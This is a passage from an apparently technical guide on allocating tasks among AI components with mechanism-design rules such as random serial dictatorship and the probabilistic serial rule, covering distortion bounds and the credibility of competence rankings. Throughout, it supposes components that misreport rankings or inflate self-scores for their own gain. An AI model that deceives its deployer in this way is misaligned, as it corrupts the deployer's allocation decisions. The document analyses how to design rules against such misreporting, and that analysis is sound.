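Asking components for utilities instead of rankings wouldn't solve the problem. Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that no rule can simultaneously be strategyproof, treat components with the same utilities equally, and be efficient by their actual utilities. Zhou's standard of efficiency is more demanding than Bogomolnaia and Moulin's, but the theorem also covers rules that use reported utilities. The theorem is why Hylland and Zeckhauser's artificial currency can't guarantee honest reports.

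### When to accept a manipulable rule

The incentive to lie under the probabilistic serial rule shrinks as the numbers grow. Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, prove that if there are enough identical copies of each task, a component with given utilities can never gain by lying, whatever the others report. In the example of the profitable lie, this happens quickly. Suppose there are several copies of each task and equally many components of each kind, and only one component lies:

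| Copies of each task | Honest report | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 7.60 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 7.43 |
| 100 | 7.50 | 7.01 |

With many copies, one component hardly affects when each task runs out, so a component that misreports only spends time eating b that it could have spent eating a.

Having more tasks and components doesn't protect immediate acceptance in the same way. With 100 copies of each task and 100 components each like X, Y and Z, an honest X still finds B full in round 2 and gets C. An X that ranks B first gets ahead of a Z and gains four points, because the lie doesn't depend on changing how popular B is.

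Large numbers also help RSD. Che and Kojima prove that with many copies of each task, its chances converge to those of the probabilistic serial rule, so RSD's waste shrinks along with the incentive to lie under the other rule. They cite a 2006 comparison by Parag Pathak, using data on about 8,000 students in New York City, in which many students had better chances under the probabilistic serial rule but the difference was small. A deployer with thousands of similar tickets therefore loses little by keeping RSD. But if the components are unsure how popular each task is, both rules can remain inefficient however many copies there are, and Che and Kojima show that no strategyproof rule with equal treatment avoids this.

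When every task is unique, lying is somewhat riskier for a component that doesn't know the other reports. Suppose component 1 isn't sure whether component 2's ranking is b, a, c or b, c, a. In the first case, the lie gains it 0.50. In the second, honesty would get it a for certain, worth 10, while the lie would yield 9.67, a loss of 0.33. The lie is therefore worthwhile if component 1 thinks the first case is more than 40 percent likely. A rough guess may be enough, and components from the same supplier can probably guess one another's rankings rather well. The deployer should at least keep earlier reports private.

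Finding the best lie can also be hard. Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also mention an experiment in which people didn't manipulate the rule optimally. Neither finding is very reassuring when there are only three tasks, because a component that knows the others' reports can try all six possible rankings.

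Their own result is that a lie can multiply a component's expected utility by at most 1.5, if there are at least as many components as tasks and no task has negative utility. The worst cases occur when a component values some tasks at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0, so that its utility is roughly the time it spends eating good tasks. Eating lasts one unit of time in total, so if an honest component spends at least 2/3 of the time on good tasks, a lie can raise its utility by a factor of at most about 1.5. The other cases are harder to prove. The lie in the example raises utility by a factor of 8/7.5, or about 1.07, and in simulations the average gains were small even with few components.

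That bound doesn't cover a deployer with more tasks than components, and it doesn't measure how much a lie harms the other components. It still compares well with immediate acceptance, under which X multiplied its utility by five. The case for RSD is strongest when a deployer has a few unique tasks, particularly with three components, where RSD is already ordinally efficient. With four or more, the probabilistic serial rule is worth considering if the components know little about one another and haven't learned to exploit the rule. Immediate acceptance is harder to recommend because its rewards for lying are larger and don't shrink as the numbers grow.

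### Whether asking only for rankings creates lies

All these rules ask for nothing but a ranking. Carroll asks whether that restriction can itself get in the way of honesty, even if the planner's goal depends only on rankings. His simplest example has one agent and four outcomes. The planner wants to match the agent's ranking to one of two coin flips:

| Agent's ranking | What the planner wants |
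|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | An even chance of a or d |
| b, c, a, d | An even chance of b or c |
| a, b, c, d | Either of the two |

The planner can achieve this by letting the agent choose between the coin flips. An agent with either of the first two rankings will choose the right one, whatever its utilities, and either choice is right for an agent with the third ranking.

If the planner asks for a ranking instead, it has to decide in advance which coin flip to give an agent that reports a, b, c, d. Suppose it chooses the flip between a and d. An agent with utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 0 expects 5 from that flip and 8.5 from the one between b and c, so it will falsely report b, c, a, d. If the planner chooses the flip between b and c, an agent with utilities of 10, 3, 2 and 0 will lie to get the other flip. Neither agent would have a reason to lie if it could choose between the flips directly.

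The case is similar when X and two components like Y all rank the tasks the same way. Ranking B first under immediate acceptance amounts to choosing B for certain over a chance of A. A deployer could offer that choice openly, and X could then take B without misreporting its ranking. But if two components chose B, they would have to draw lots for it, so each would still have to guess the others' choices.

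Carroll's main argument for rankings doesn't directly cover task allocation, because it requires agents who are never indifferent between two outcomes, and a component is normally indifferent among all allocations that give it the same task. He extends the argument to allocation by requiring that the rule also work for agents whose preferences between lotteries don't follow expected utility, for instance because they give bad outcomes less weight than their probability warrants. If no ranking rule can achieve a goal, as is the case for ordinal efficiency with equal treatment, then no rule that lets agents choose between lotteries can achieve it while meeting this requirement.

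A deployer may not need that much robustness if it knows that its components maximise the expected value of a fixed reward. It usually can't assume this of language models, because the strength of their preferences can change with presentation, as Buchanan and Foster found.

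## How much value is lost when only rankings are known

In the X-Y-Z example, random serial dictatorship (RSD), under which the components take turns choosing tasks in a random order, averages a total utility of 14.67 out of a possible 17, a loss of about 14 percent. The deployer can't calculate this loss because it depends on the hidden utilities, and other utilities that fit the same rankings would make it larger or smaller. But the deployer can work out how large the loss could be.

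Distortion measures this worst case. For a rule f that sees only rankings, it is

distortion(f) = sup over u of [max over μ of Σᵢ uᵢ(μᵢ)] / E[Σᵢ uᵢ(fᵢ(P))],

where u ranges over all the utilities the components might have, P is the set of honest rankings that follow from u, and E averages over any lottery in the rule. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always reaches the best total, and a distortion of 4 means that it guarantees only a quarter of it. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006 to study voting.

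### Why totals need a common scale

Suppose components X and Y both prefer task A to task B, and a rule without lotteries gives A to X. If A is worth 1 to X and 1,000 to Y, and B is worth nothing to either, the rule achieves a total utility of 1 out of a possible 1,000. Y's utility for A could be arbitrarily large, so the distortion has no upper limit.

A lottery limits the loss. Under RSD with n components, each component has a 1/n chance of choosing first, in which case it gets its favourite task, so the average total is at least 1/n of the best possible total as long as no utility is negative. But Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2018) note in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching* that the loss can be that large. If 100 components all rank task A first and nearly all the value comes from giving it to one of them, RSD gives it to that component with a probability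 of only 1/100.

To get better guarantees, theorists assume that the components' utilities share a scale. There are two common choices:

- Each component's utilities are non-negative and sum to one.
- Each component's utilities run from zero for its worst task to one for its best.

The choice of scale affects the size of the loss. RSD loses 14 percent of the best total if each row of the X-Y-Z table is scaled to sum to one, and 9 percent if each row is scaled to run from zero to one. RSD doesn't use the scale, so the deployer doesn't have to rescale anything.

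Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2015), in *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, defend the sum-to-one scale by arguing that it gives every agent equal influence, as if each had the same amount of play money to spend on the items. That argument works for AI components if each serves a different client and the clients have equal claims. It is weak if the components handle parts of one larger aim, because avoiding the wolf may matter far more than finding food, and either scale would hide that difference.

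Each scale also has a technical drawback. The sum-to-one scale needs a meaningful zero. Utilities of 6, 5, 1 and of 5, 4, 0 lead to the same choices between lotteries, but the first set becomes 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 and the second 0.56, 0.44, 0. The zero-to-one scale avoids this problem but exaggerates small differences. A component with utilities of 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 gets 1, 0.5 and 0, as if it strongly preferred its first choice to its last.

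If a component's utility is its chance of success, the deployer should use neither scale, because chances can already be compared across components. A component that succeeds at every task 90 percent of the time would look identical to one that succeeds 1 percent of the time if each component's utilities were rescaled to sum to one. Some of the guarantees below require only that every utility lie between 0 and 1, so they cover this case.

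### A hundred components in ten groups

Even when each component's utilities are scaled to sum to one, a rule that uses only rankings can lose most of the value. Suppose a deployer has 100 tasks and 100 components, in ten groups of ten. All the members of a group submit the same ranking, and each group has a different favourite task. In each group, one member values the favourite at nearly 1 and every other task at nearly 0. The other nine value every task at about 0.01, with the favourite very slightly ahead.

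| | Number | Value each gets in the best allocation | Value each expects if identical rankings get equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 10 | 1 | at most 0.1 |
| Lukewarm | 90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 100 | 10.9 | at most 1.9 |

The best allocation gives each keen component its favourite. A rule that treats identical rankings alike must give all ten members of a group the same chance of getting the favourite, which is at most one in ten. Such a rule therefore achieves a total value of at most 1.9, compared with 10.9 for the best allocation, and loses at least 83 percent of the value.

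Favouring some components over others doesn't improve the worst case. A rule that always favoured the component with the lowest serial number would do well if that component were the keen one. But under any rule, at least one member of each group has at most a one-in-ten chance of getting the favourite task, and that member might be the keen one.

The same argument works for k groups of k components, with n = k² components in total. The best total is about k + 1 − 1/k, and the rule gets at most about 2 − 1/k, so for large n the ratio is about half the square root of n:

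| Components | Best total | Most the rule can reach | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 101.0 | 2.0 | 50.7 |

Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, prove that the loss can grow with the square root of n under either scale. In their example for the zero-to-one scale, 100 components submit the same ranking. The first component values only its top task at nearly 1, the second its top two, and so on up to the tenth, while each of the other 90 values only its top task at nearly 1. All other values are nearly 0. Assigning the top task to the first component, the second task to the second, and so on yields a total of about 10. Because the rankings are identical, a rule that treats the components equally must assign the tasks by uniform lottery, which yields an expected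 total of about (1 + 2 + … + 10 + 90)/100 = 1.45.

### What random serial dictatorship guarantees

RSD's loss never grows faster than the square root of n, so up to a constant factor no rule based on rankings has a better worst case. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove this for the zero-to-one scale by first showing that the worst cases have all values close to 0 or 1. Let k be the number of components that get a task worth nearly 1 in the best allocation. The rest of the argument, in outline, counts how quickly RSD can spoil that allocation:

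1. Each turn spoils the plan for at most two of the k components: the one that chooses, and one whose intended task it may take.
2. After t turns, at least k − 2t of the k components are therefore still waiting with their intended tasks free. The next component to choose is one of them with probability at least (k − 2t)/(n − t).
3. A component chosen this way gets its intended task or one it likes better, so it adds nearly 1 to the total.
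4. Over the first k/2 turns, these contributions add up to at least about k²/(4n).

The first component to choose also gets a task worth 1, so RSD's total is at least 1. The loss is therefore at most a factor of k, and also at most a factor of about 4n/k. The smaller of these bounds is at most 2√n for any k.

When each component's utilities sum to one, the expected total is at least 1 for another reason. A component that reports its true ranking has probability t/n of being among the first t to choose, in which case it gets one of its top t tasks. This holds for every t, so its expected utility is at least the 1/n it would get from a uniform lottery. Adding this up over the n components gives the bound.

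Adamczyk and colleagues give a more informative bound. If every value lies between 0 and 1 and the best total is V, RSD averages at least V²/(en), where e is about 2.72. They also show that for every whole number V up to n, there are cases in which no strategyproof rule can do noticeably better than V²/n. For 100 components, the bounds are:

| Best total | RSD averages at least | Limit for any strategyproof rule in the hardest cases |
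|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.3 | 6.25 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 25 |
| 90 | 29.8 | 81 |

RSD's guaranteed share of the best total rises from about 4 percent in the first row to 33 percent in the last. The deployer therefore risks losing the most value when only a few components could get a task they value highly and many others compete for the same tasks.

These bounds apply to unscaled chances of success, provided success counts the same on every task. On either common scale, RSD's total is at least 1. Combining the two bounds shows that its distortion is at most √(en), which is 16.5 for 100 components. The examples above show that the true worst case is at least 5.7 on the sum-to-one scale and 6.9 on the zero-to-one scale.

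The loss is much smaller if every task is worth either 1 (acceptable) or 0 (useless) to each component. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that RSD then achieves at least a third of the best total, however many components there are, if components break ties at random. In simulations of a difficult case, it achieved about 44 percent of the best total. With these values, a deployer could also reach the best total with a strategyproof rule that draws at random from all the allocations that give as many components as possible an acceptable task. Listing those allocations is practical only for a small pool.

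These guarantees require the lottery. Suppose 100 components all rank A first and form 50 pairs, where the two members of each pair share a second choice that differs from every other pair's. A rule without a lottery must give A to some component, which may value every task at 0.01. In each of the other 49 pairs, at least one member does not get the pair's second choice, and it may have valued A and that task at 0.5 each. A member that does get the second choice may have valued only A. The rule then achieves a total value of about 0.01, when about 25 was possible. Without a lottery, the loss can grow with the square of n.

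### Small pools

These large factors come from large pools. For three components on the zero-to-one scale, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues calculate that RSD achieves at least two-thirds of the best total, and that no other rule based on rankings guarantees more. In the worst case, all three components rank the tasks A, B, C, but one values B almost as much as A while the other two value only A. The best total is then nearly 2, while giving each component an equal chance at each task yields an expected total of about 4/3.

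Asking for numbers helps a little here. Let α be the value of a component's second choice on the zero-to-one scale. The researchers give the first component in the order a lottery that depends on its reported α:

| Task | Probability | If α = 0 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | (6 − 2α³)/8 | 75% | 50% |
| Second choice | (1 + 3α²)/8 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Last choice | (1 − 3α² + 2α³)/8 | 12.5% | 0% |

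A component that reports a higher α gives up some chance of its first choice for a better chance of its second. The formulas set this trade-off so that a component maximises its expected utility by reporting its true α. The second component then chooses freely, and the third takes what is left. This method raises the guarantee from 66.7 to 69.9 percent, which hardly seems worth the extra complexity.

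The deployer can also ask how large the loss could be for the rankings it has actually received. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for voting, where each voter's utilities sum to one. It proves that, for any given rankings, there is a worst case in which each voter values its top few options equally and the rest at zero. The number of top options can differ between voters, but the analyst only has to check a limited set of possibilities.

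Their reasoning carries over to task allocation, because it treats each agent's utilities separately. For the rankings in the X-Y-Z example, with each row summing to 12, the worst case for RSD is:

| | A | B | C | Value in the best allocation | Average value under RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 (gets B) | 4 |
| Y | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 (gets A) | 6 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 (gets C) | 4 |
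| Total | | | | 22 | 14 |

RSD therefore achieves at least 14/22, or 64 percent, of the best total for any utilities that fit these rankings and this scale. No other lottery guarantees more for these three rankings. The deployer can work this out from the rankings and the scale, without knowing the utilities.

### When components report strategically

The guarantees for RSD assume honest rankings, which is reasonable because RSD is strategyproof. Rules that aren't strategyproof can be judged by their price of anarchy, the ratio of the best total utility to the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues show that this ratio grows with the square root of n both for RSD and for the probabilistic serial rule, under which components acquire shares of the tasks over time. The incentive to lie under probabilistic serial therefore doesn't make its worst case much worse than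 RSD's.

They also prove that no rule has a price of anarchy that grows more slowly, even if components report numerical utilities. Their proof uses groups like those in the 100-component example. Suppose that all 100 components are lukewarm at first, that each one values the tasks other than its group's favourite equally, and that their reports form an equilibrium. In each group, some member has at most a one-in-ten chance of getting the favourite. If that member becomes keen, its expected utility still depends only on that chance, which it still cannot raise by changing its report. The old reports therefore remain an equilibrium, and the total is still about 1.9 out of 10.9.

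The components cannot settle on a better equilibrium under any rule that lets each of them secure at least the equivalent of a uniform lottery. Suppose ten keen components each value a different one of ten tasks at 1, while the other 90 value each of those ten tasks at 0.1. Each of the 90 can secure a one-in-ten chance of getting one of the ten tasks. Together they take nine of the ten on average, leaving one for the keen components. Guaranteeing every component a fair share therefore limits the total value to 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, while the best possible total is 10.

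Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that a planner who wants to maximise total utility gains nothing by asking for more than rankings. This holds for how the worst case grows with n, but it doesn't rule out gains in particular cases, such as the one where X puts B first under immediate acceptance and all three components benefit.

### Measures based on rank alone

One way to avoid the question of scale is to ignore strength of preference when measuring success, not just when allocating tasks. In *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, Bhalgat, Chakrabarty and Khanna (2011) propose choosing any allocation as a benchmark and counting the components that do at least as well as they would under it. They prove that in large pools, RSD satisfies at least about half the components on average, whatever the benchmark. The probabilistic serial rule also satisfies at least half.

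No rule can guarantee that, on average, much more than half of the components do at least as well as they would under a benchmark allocation. Suppose all n components submit the same ranking and the benchmark is a random allocation. The component that gets the k-th best task does at least as well as under the benchmark with probability (n − k + 1)/n, because n − k + 1 of the n tasks are no better than its own. The average over k is (n + 1)/(2n), or 50.5 percent for 100 components.

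Bhalgat and colleagues also consider utilities that fall in equal steps, from 1 for the first choice to 1/n for the last. Any serial dictatorship then achieves at least half the best total, because the t-th component to choose gets its t-th choice or better. RSD's worst case is between 52.6 and 66.7 percent of the best total. The probabilistic serial rule guarantees about 66 percent.

These figures look far better than a loss that grows with the square root of n because they measure something different. In the 100-component example, RSD could satisfy half the components without satisfying any of the keen ones, because 90 of the 100 are lukewarm. A deployer should use a rank-based measure if each step down a ranking lowers utility by about the same amount for every component. If a few components stand to lose much more utility than the others, such a measure can hide most of the loss.

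### When the utilities have a structure

The bad examples depend on a component that values one task at nearly 1 and is indifferent to the others, when no other component values that task much. The guarantees improve if the deployer has reason to think this doesn't happen.

Anshelevich and Zhu (2017), in *Tradeoffs Between Information and Ordinal Approximation for Bipartite Matching*, assume that for any two components i and j and any two tasks a and b,

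uᵢ(a) ≤ uᵢ(b) + uⱼ(a) + uⱼ(b).

Under this condition, a uniform lottery that ignores the rankings achieves at least a third of the best total. RSD achieves at least 1/(1 + √2), or about 41 percent, for any number of components. The condition fails in the 100-component example, where its left side can be nearly 1 while its right side is about 0.02.

Their condition comes from models in which value is a distance, as when a team gains from members with different skills. There is no obvious reason for it to hold for a typical list of tasks. Anshelevich and Zhu also give a bound that a deployer can check more easily. If the highest value of any task to any component is at most β times the lowest, RSD loses at most a factor of √(β − 3/4) + 1/2. For chances of success ranging from 20 to 80 percent, β is 4 and this factor is 2.3, compared with a factor of at most 4 for any allocation.

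In other models, distance is a cost. Components and tasks have positions in some space, and a component works more cheaply on tasks close to its specialty. The deployer wants the lowest total cost, and each component ranks the nearest task first. Small mistakes can now be very expensive in relative terms. Suppose four components sit at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and four tasks sit at −1.01, 1, 3 and 7. The best allocation sends the first component to −1.01 and costs 1.01, since the others have a task exactly where they are. Under serial dictatorship from left to right, the costs are:

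| Component at | Takes the task at | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | −1.01 | 8.01 |

The total is 15.01, about 15 times the best possible, and each further component in the same pattern would roughly double it. A random order rarely produces a total this high. The component at 1 loses its task only if the one at 0 chooses before it, and the component at 7 loses its task only if all four choose from left to right, which happens once in 24 draws. RSD's total therefore averages about 3.

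The results that Gkatzelis, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Facility Assignment with Partial Information*, report for total cost depend heavily on what the deployer knows. For n components, the worst-case ratios of the actual cost to the lowest possible cost are:

| What the deployer knows | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Rankings, using serial dictatorship | grows exponentially with n |
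| Rankings, using RSD | between n^0.29 and n |
| Rankings, if everything lies on a line | 3 |
| Rankings and the distances between tasks | 3 |
| Approvals and the distances between tasks | 2.41 |
| All three, if everything lies on a line | 2 |

Except for those of the two named rules, these ratios are the best that a rule without a lottery can guarantee. If the deployer knows only the rankings and the space can have any shape, the ratio grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n under every rule.

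Approvals provide a little numerical information, because a component approves every task whose cost to it is at most α times its lowest cost. The deployer estimates the cost of any other task as the distance from that task to the nearest one the component approves, then picks the allocation with the lowest estimated total. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most the larger of α and 2 + 1/α. This bound is lowest at α = 1 + √2, where both equal about 2.41. Neither approvals nor distances guarantee anything alone, but together they give a better guarantee than rankings with distances, even though each component only divides its tasks into approved and unapproved.

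### Asking for a few numbers

Numbers can also help when the tasks have no positions. In the 100-component example, the deployer could reach the full 10.9 if every component honestly reported one number, the value of its favourite task. The keen components would report 1 and the lukewarm ones 0.01.

Asking each component for the value of one task, in addition to its ranking, isn't always enough. Suppose 100 components all value task A at 0.5 and are split into 50 pairs, each of which shares its own second choice. In every pair, one member also values the second choice at 0.5, while the other values it at almost nothing. All the components state the same value for A, so a rule without a lottery may give every second choice to the member that hardly values it.

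*Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) studies how the loss shrinks as the deployer learns more values. Its rule receives full rankings and a prediction of each component's values for its top k tasks, on the sum-to-one scale. The rule sets all other values to zero and picks the allocation with the highest predicted total, while ensuring that at least one component gets its favourite task. If the predictions are right, the loss is at most a factor of n/k + 2. For 100 components, that factor is 102 when k is 1 and 12 when k is 10. The paper also proves that no rule without a lottery can do much better, since the loss can still reach (n + 1)/(2(k + 1)), or about 25 when k is 1 and 4.6 when k is 10.

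If the predictions are wrong, the loss can reach a factor of n², as it can for the best rule that uses only rankings and no lottery. A deployer who has ruled out lotteries therefore risks little by using predictions. Choosing them over RSD is riskier, because RSD's factor for 100 components is never more than 16.5.

A deployer can limit that gamble with a coin flip, an approach that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues mention but consider too simple to analyse. If the coin lands heads, the deployer uses the allocation that is best according to a full set of predicted values, and otherwise it runs RSD. If the predictions are right, the average total is at least half the best possible. If they are wrong, it is at least half of what RSD would achieve, so for 100 components the loss is at most a factor of 33. The method is also strategyproof if the predictions come from the deployer's own data, because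 a component's report has no effect on heads and a component can't gain by misreporting to RSD on tails.

If the deployer has no data of its own, it can ask each component a few questions about how much particular tasks are worth. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis, 2026) describes a method that Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues developed for voting and matching. The deployer already has the component's ranking, so it can use binary search to find the last task worth at least half as much as the top-ranked one. It asks about the task in the middle of the list, then about the middle of whichever half contains the answer, and keeps halving until it finds the task. For 100 tasks, this takes about seven questions. The deployer then repeats the search with thresholds of a quarter and an eighth.

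The deployer thus sorts the 100 tasks into four bands with about 20 questions. It counts each task at the lowest value in its band, which is zero for the last band, and chooses the allocation with the highest total. This underestimates tasks in the upper three bands by at most a factor of 2, so the chosen allocation is worth at least half of what the best allocation gains from those bands.

Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis themselves study a harder problem, in which both sides of the match have utilities and the result must rule out justified envy. (For a deployer, the second set of utilities could be how much it values each component's work on each task.) They compare each result with the best allocation that meets this requirement:

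| Information | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Rankings, without a lottery | unbounded |
| Rankings, with a coin flip to decide which side applies under deferred acceptance | 2 |
| Rankings and one question per participant, without a lottery | 2 |
| Rankings and about log(1 + nε)/ε questions per participant, up to a constant factor | 1 + ε |

To get below 2 at all, the number of questions per participant must grow with the logarithm of n, or with n itself if the deployer has to fix the questions in advance. The first question is therefore very useful, but improving further takes many more questions.

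The results for approvals and numerical questions assume honest answers. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' model allows for wrong predictions but assumes the rankings are correct. A component may answer dishonestly if it stands to gain. In the 100-component example, a lukewarm component that claims to value its favourite at 1 gets a chance at a task it slightly prefers. If all ten members of each group do this, the deployer must again choose at random, and the total falls from 10.9 to 1.9.

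Asking components for more than their rankings would not solve this problem. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang proved in 2014 that every strategyproof rule, even one that uses numerical utilities, can reduce total value by a factor that grows with the square root of n. So if a rule that asks for numbers reliably does better than that, at least one component will sometimes gain by misreporting them.

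## Combining rankings of competence with the deployer's own measurements

Under serial dictatorship and the other strategyproof rules, a component cannot gain by misreporting its preferences among tasks, but a deployer who cares about output needs to know which tasks the component does well. To judge this, the deployer can combine each component's competence ranking with other evidence, such as trial runs, assessments by other components and the results of finished work.

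A component's competence ranking stays the same if it overstates all its chances of success equally, but the ranking can't show whether X is better at A than Y is. The deployer can find that out by testing. If X ranks the tasks A, B, C from best to worst and the deployer measures X's chance of success on A at 60 percent, the ranking implies that X's chances on B and C are lower. If the deployer then measures Z's chance on B at 65 percent, it can choose Z over X for B without testing X on B.

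### When a comparative claim is credible

This works only if X's ranking is honest. In the inflation game, a component's scores carried no information because a higher score always helped it. A ranking is harder to inflate, since moving one task up moves another down. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) studies when this trade-off makes a ranking believable. In its model, an expert knows the quality of several items and makes claims that nobody can check and that do not directly affect the expert's payoff, as when a professor ranks students for an employer.

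Suppose X's chances of success on A and B are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and X's goal is to make the deployer's estimates of both as high as possible. Before X reports anything, the deployer estimates 50 percent for each task. If X reports that it is better at A, and the deployer believes it, the estimates become 67 percent for A and 33 percent for B, the average values of the higher and lower of two such draws. The opposite report swaps these estimates. They total 100 either way, so X gains nothing by misreporting its ranking.

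X has a positive reason to be honest if it gains more from a high estimate on a task it does well. Let u(q, a) be its gain from a task on which its true chance is q and the deployer's estimate is a. Chakraborty and Harbaugh require that, whenever q′ ≥ q and a′ ≥ a,

u(q′, a′) + u(q, a) ≥ u(q′, a) + u(q, a′).

X does at least as well when the higher estimate goes to the task X is better at as when it goes to the other task. If the deployer's interests have the same property and the tasks are alike in advance, an honest ranking is an equilibrium, however strongly X would like to exaggerate its competence on each task alone. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because it depends on what the deployer believes.

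Long rankings can be informative. If X honestly ranks three tasks, the deployer's best estimate of X's chance of success on the middle one is 50 percent, with a typical error of 22 points. With 99 tasks, that error falls to 5 points. But these figures are valid only if the deployer knows how X's chances are distributed across tasks. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a stock analyst whose ranking reveals how each stock compares with the others but not whether the whole market will rise. Similarly, a ranking of many tasks reveals a component's relative strengths but not its general ability.

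The ranking stops being credible if X values a high estimate on one task more than on the other. Suppose a point on the estimate for A is worth twice as much to X as a point on B. Saying "I am better at A" is then worth 2 × 67 + 33 = 167 to X, and saying "I am better at B" is worth 2 × 33 + 67 = 133. X will always name A, so the deployer learns nothing from the ranking.

A deployer who knows about the bias can instead use Chakraborty and Harbaugh's formula for this case and ask the component whether its chance on B is higher than 18 points plus 0.65 times its chance on A.

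| X's answer | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Value to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 39 | 72 | 150 |
| No | 61 | 28 | 150 |

X again gains nothing by lying. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that an expert who wants the same thing whatever the facts are can always make some credible comparison of this kind. But the deployer has to know how strong the bias is to choose the right question.

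Billing by the token can also cause a problem. If a supplier's model writes more on tasks it does badly, the supplier may gain most from those tasks, which reverses the condition above. Competition could distort the ranking too, because if everyone knows that Y is excellent at A, X gains little by claiming A as its strength and may do better to claim B.

A component may also prefer to give only a partial ranking. Suppose the deployer will give X every task on which it estimates that X has at least a 60 percent chance of success. If X ranks three tasks fully, the estimates are 75, 50 and 25 percent, so X gets one task. If X names its best two tasks without ranking them, the estimate for each is 62.5 percent, so X gets both. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest this may be why some elite colleges inflate grades. A deployer should therefore require a complete ranking.

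### Asking models to compare their answers

An honest ranking helps only if the component can tell which tasks it does well. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) tested whether language models judge themselves better by comparing answers than by scoring each one. Direct scores tend to be coarse. In earlier work they cite, GPT-4 gave half of all questions a score of 0.9.

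Five models answered multiple-choice questions from 14 datasets covering science, social science and common sense, with 250 questions from each dataset. The researchers then showed each model pairs of these questions with its own answers and asked which answer it was more confident in. They paired each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random.

To turn these choices into scores, they treated every comparison as a match between two questions. One of their three methods, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each question i a score sᵢ and assumes that it wins against question j with probability

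sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ).

A question with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 in three matches out of four. Doubling every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the scores are only relative. The researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, but a deployer can't read a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance of success.

To judge the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues let the model skip the questions it was least confident about, measured its accuracy on the rest, and averaged that accuracy over every possible share of skipped questions. The table shows how many percentage points comparisons added to this average, first relative to a single direct score and then relative to a method that combines 15 sampled answers and their scores.

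| Model | Gain over direct score | Gain over repeated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

For most of these models, much of the benefit came from asking repeatedly rather than asking for comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained least because its direct scores were already good. The figures use the best of the three scoring methods for each model, which slightly favours comparisons, though the methods differed little. All five models are now old.

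A deployer usually has to allocate tasks before any component has done them. When GPT-4o compared questions without seeing its answers, its average fell from 87.2 to 81.9 percent. That is below the 84.0 percent it reached with direct scores, but it had the advantage of giving those scores along with its answers. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report direct scores given without answers, so their study doesn't show whether comparisons are better than scores before the work starts.

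### When scores carry more information than rankings

Discarding the scores can also waste information, even if nobody knows how the raters' scales differ. Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers and two items, where each reviewer scores one item chosen at random. Neither reviewer compares the two items, so there are no rankings to use, and a decision maker who ignores the scores can only choose between the items at random.

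Always choosing the item with the higher score is no better in the worst case. If one reviewer's scores are always higher than the other's, that reviewer's item always wins, and it is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no rule without randomness can guarantee to beat the coin. Their own rule chooses the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap d between the scores, for example

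½ × (1 + d/(1 + d)).

In their example, the items have true values of 4 and 7. Reviewer 1 would score them 1 and 5, and reviewer 2 would score them 6 and 8.

| Reviewer of the better item | Score of the better item | Score of the worse item | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 8 | 1 | 94% |
| Reviewer 1 | 5 | 6 | 25% |

The average is 59 percent. The rule always beats the coin because each reviewer would score the better item above the worse one. The better item's lead is 7 in the first case and −1 in the second. Their sum, 6, is the 4 points by which reviewer 1 favours the better item plus the 2 points by which reviewer 2 does. This sum is always positive, so a misleading gap is always smaller than the helpful gap in the other case, and the rule gives more weight to larger gaps.

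Wang and Shah assume that a reviewer's score always rises with the item's true value. Strategic reports break this assumption. In the inflation game, every component reports 1 whatever its true chance, so the gap is zero and the rule chooses by coin toss. The guarantee also requires reviewers to be assigned to items at random, which doesn't happen when components score themselves. X always scores X, so if X scores more generously, the error favours X every time. The result is more useful to a deployer that asks components to score work in which they have no stake and assigns the scorers at random.

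### Correcting test results with a component's own ranking

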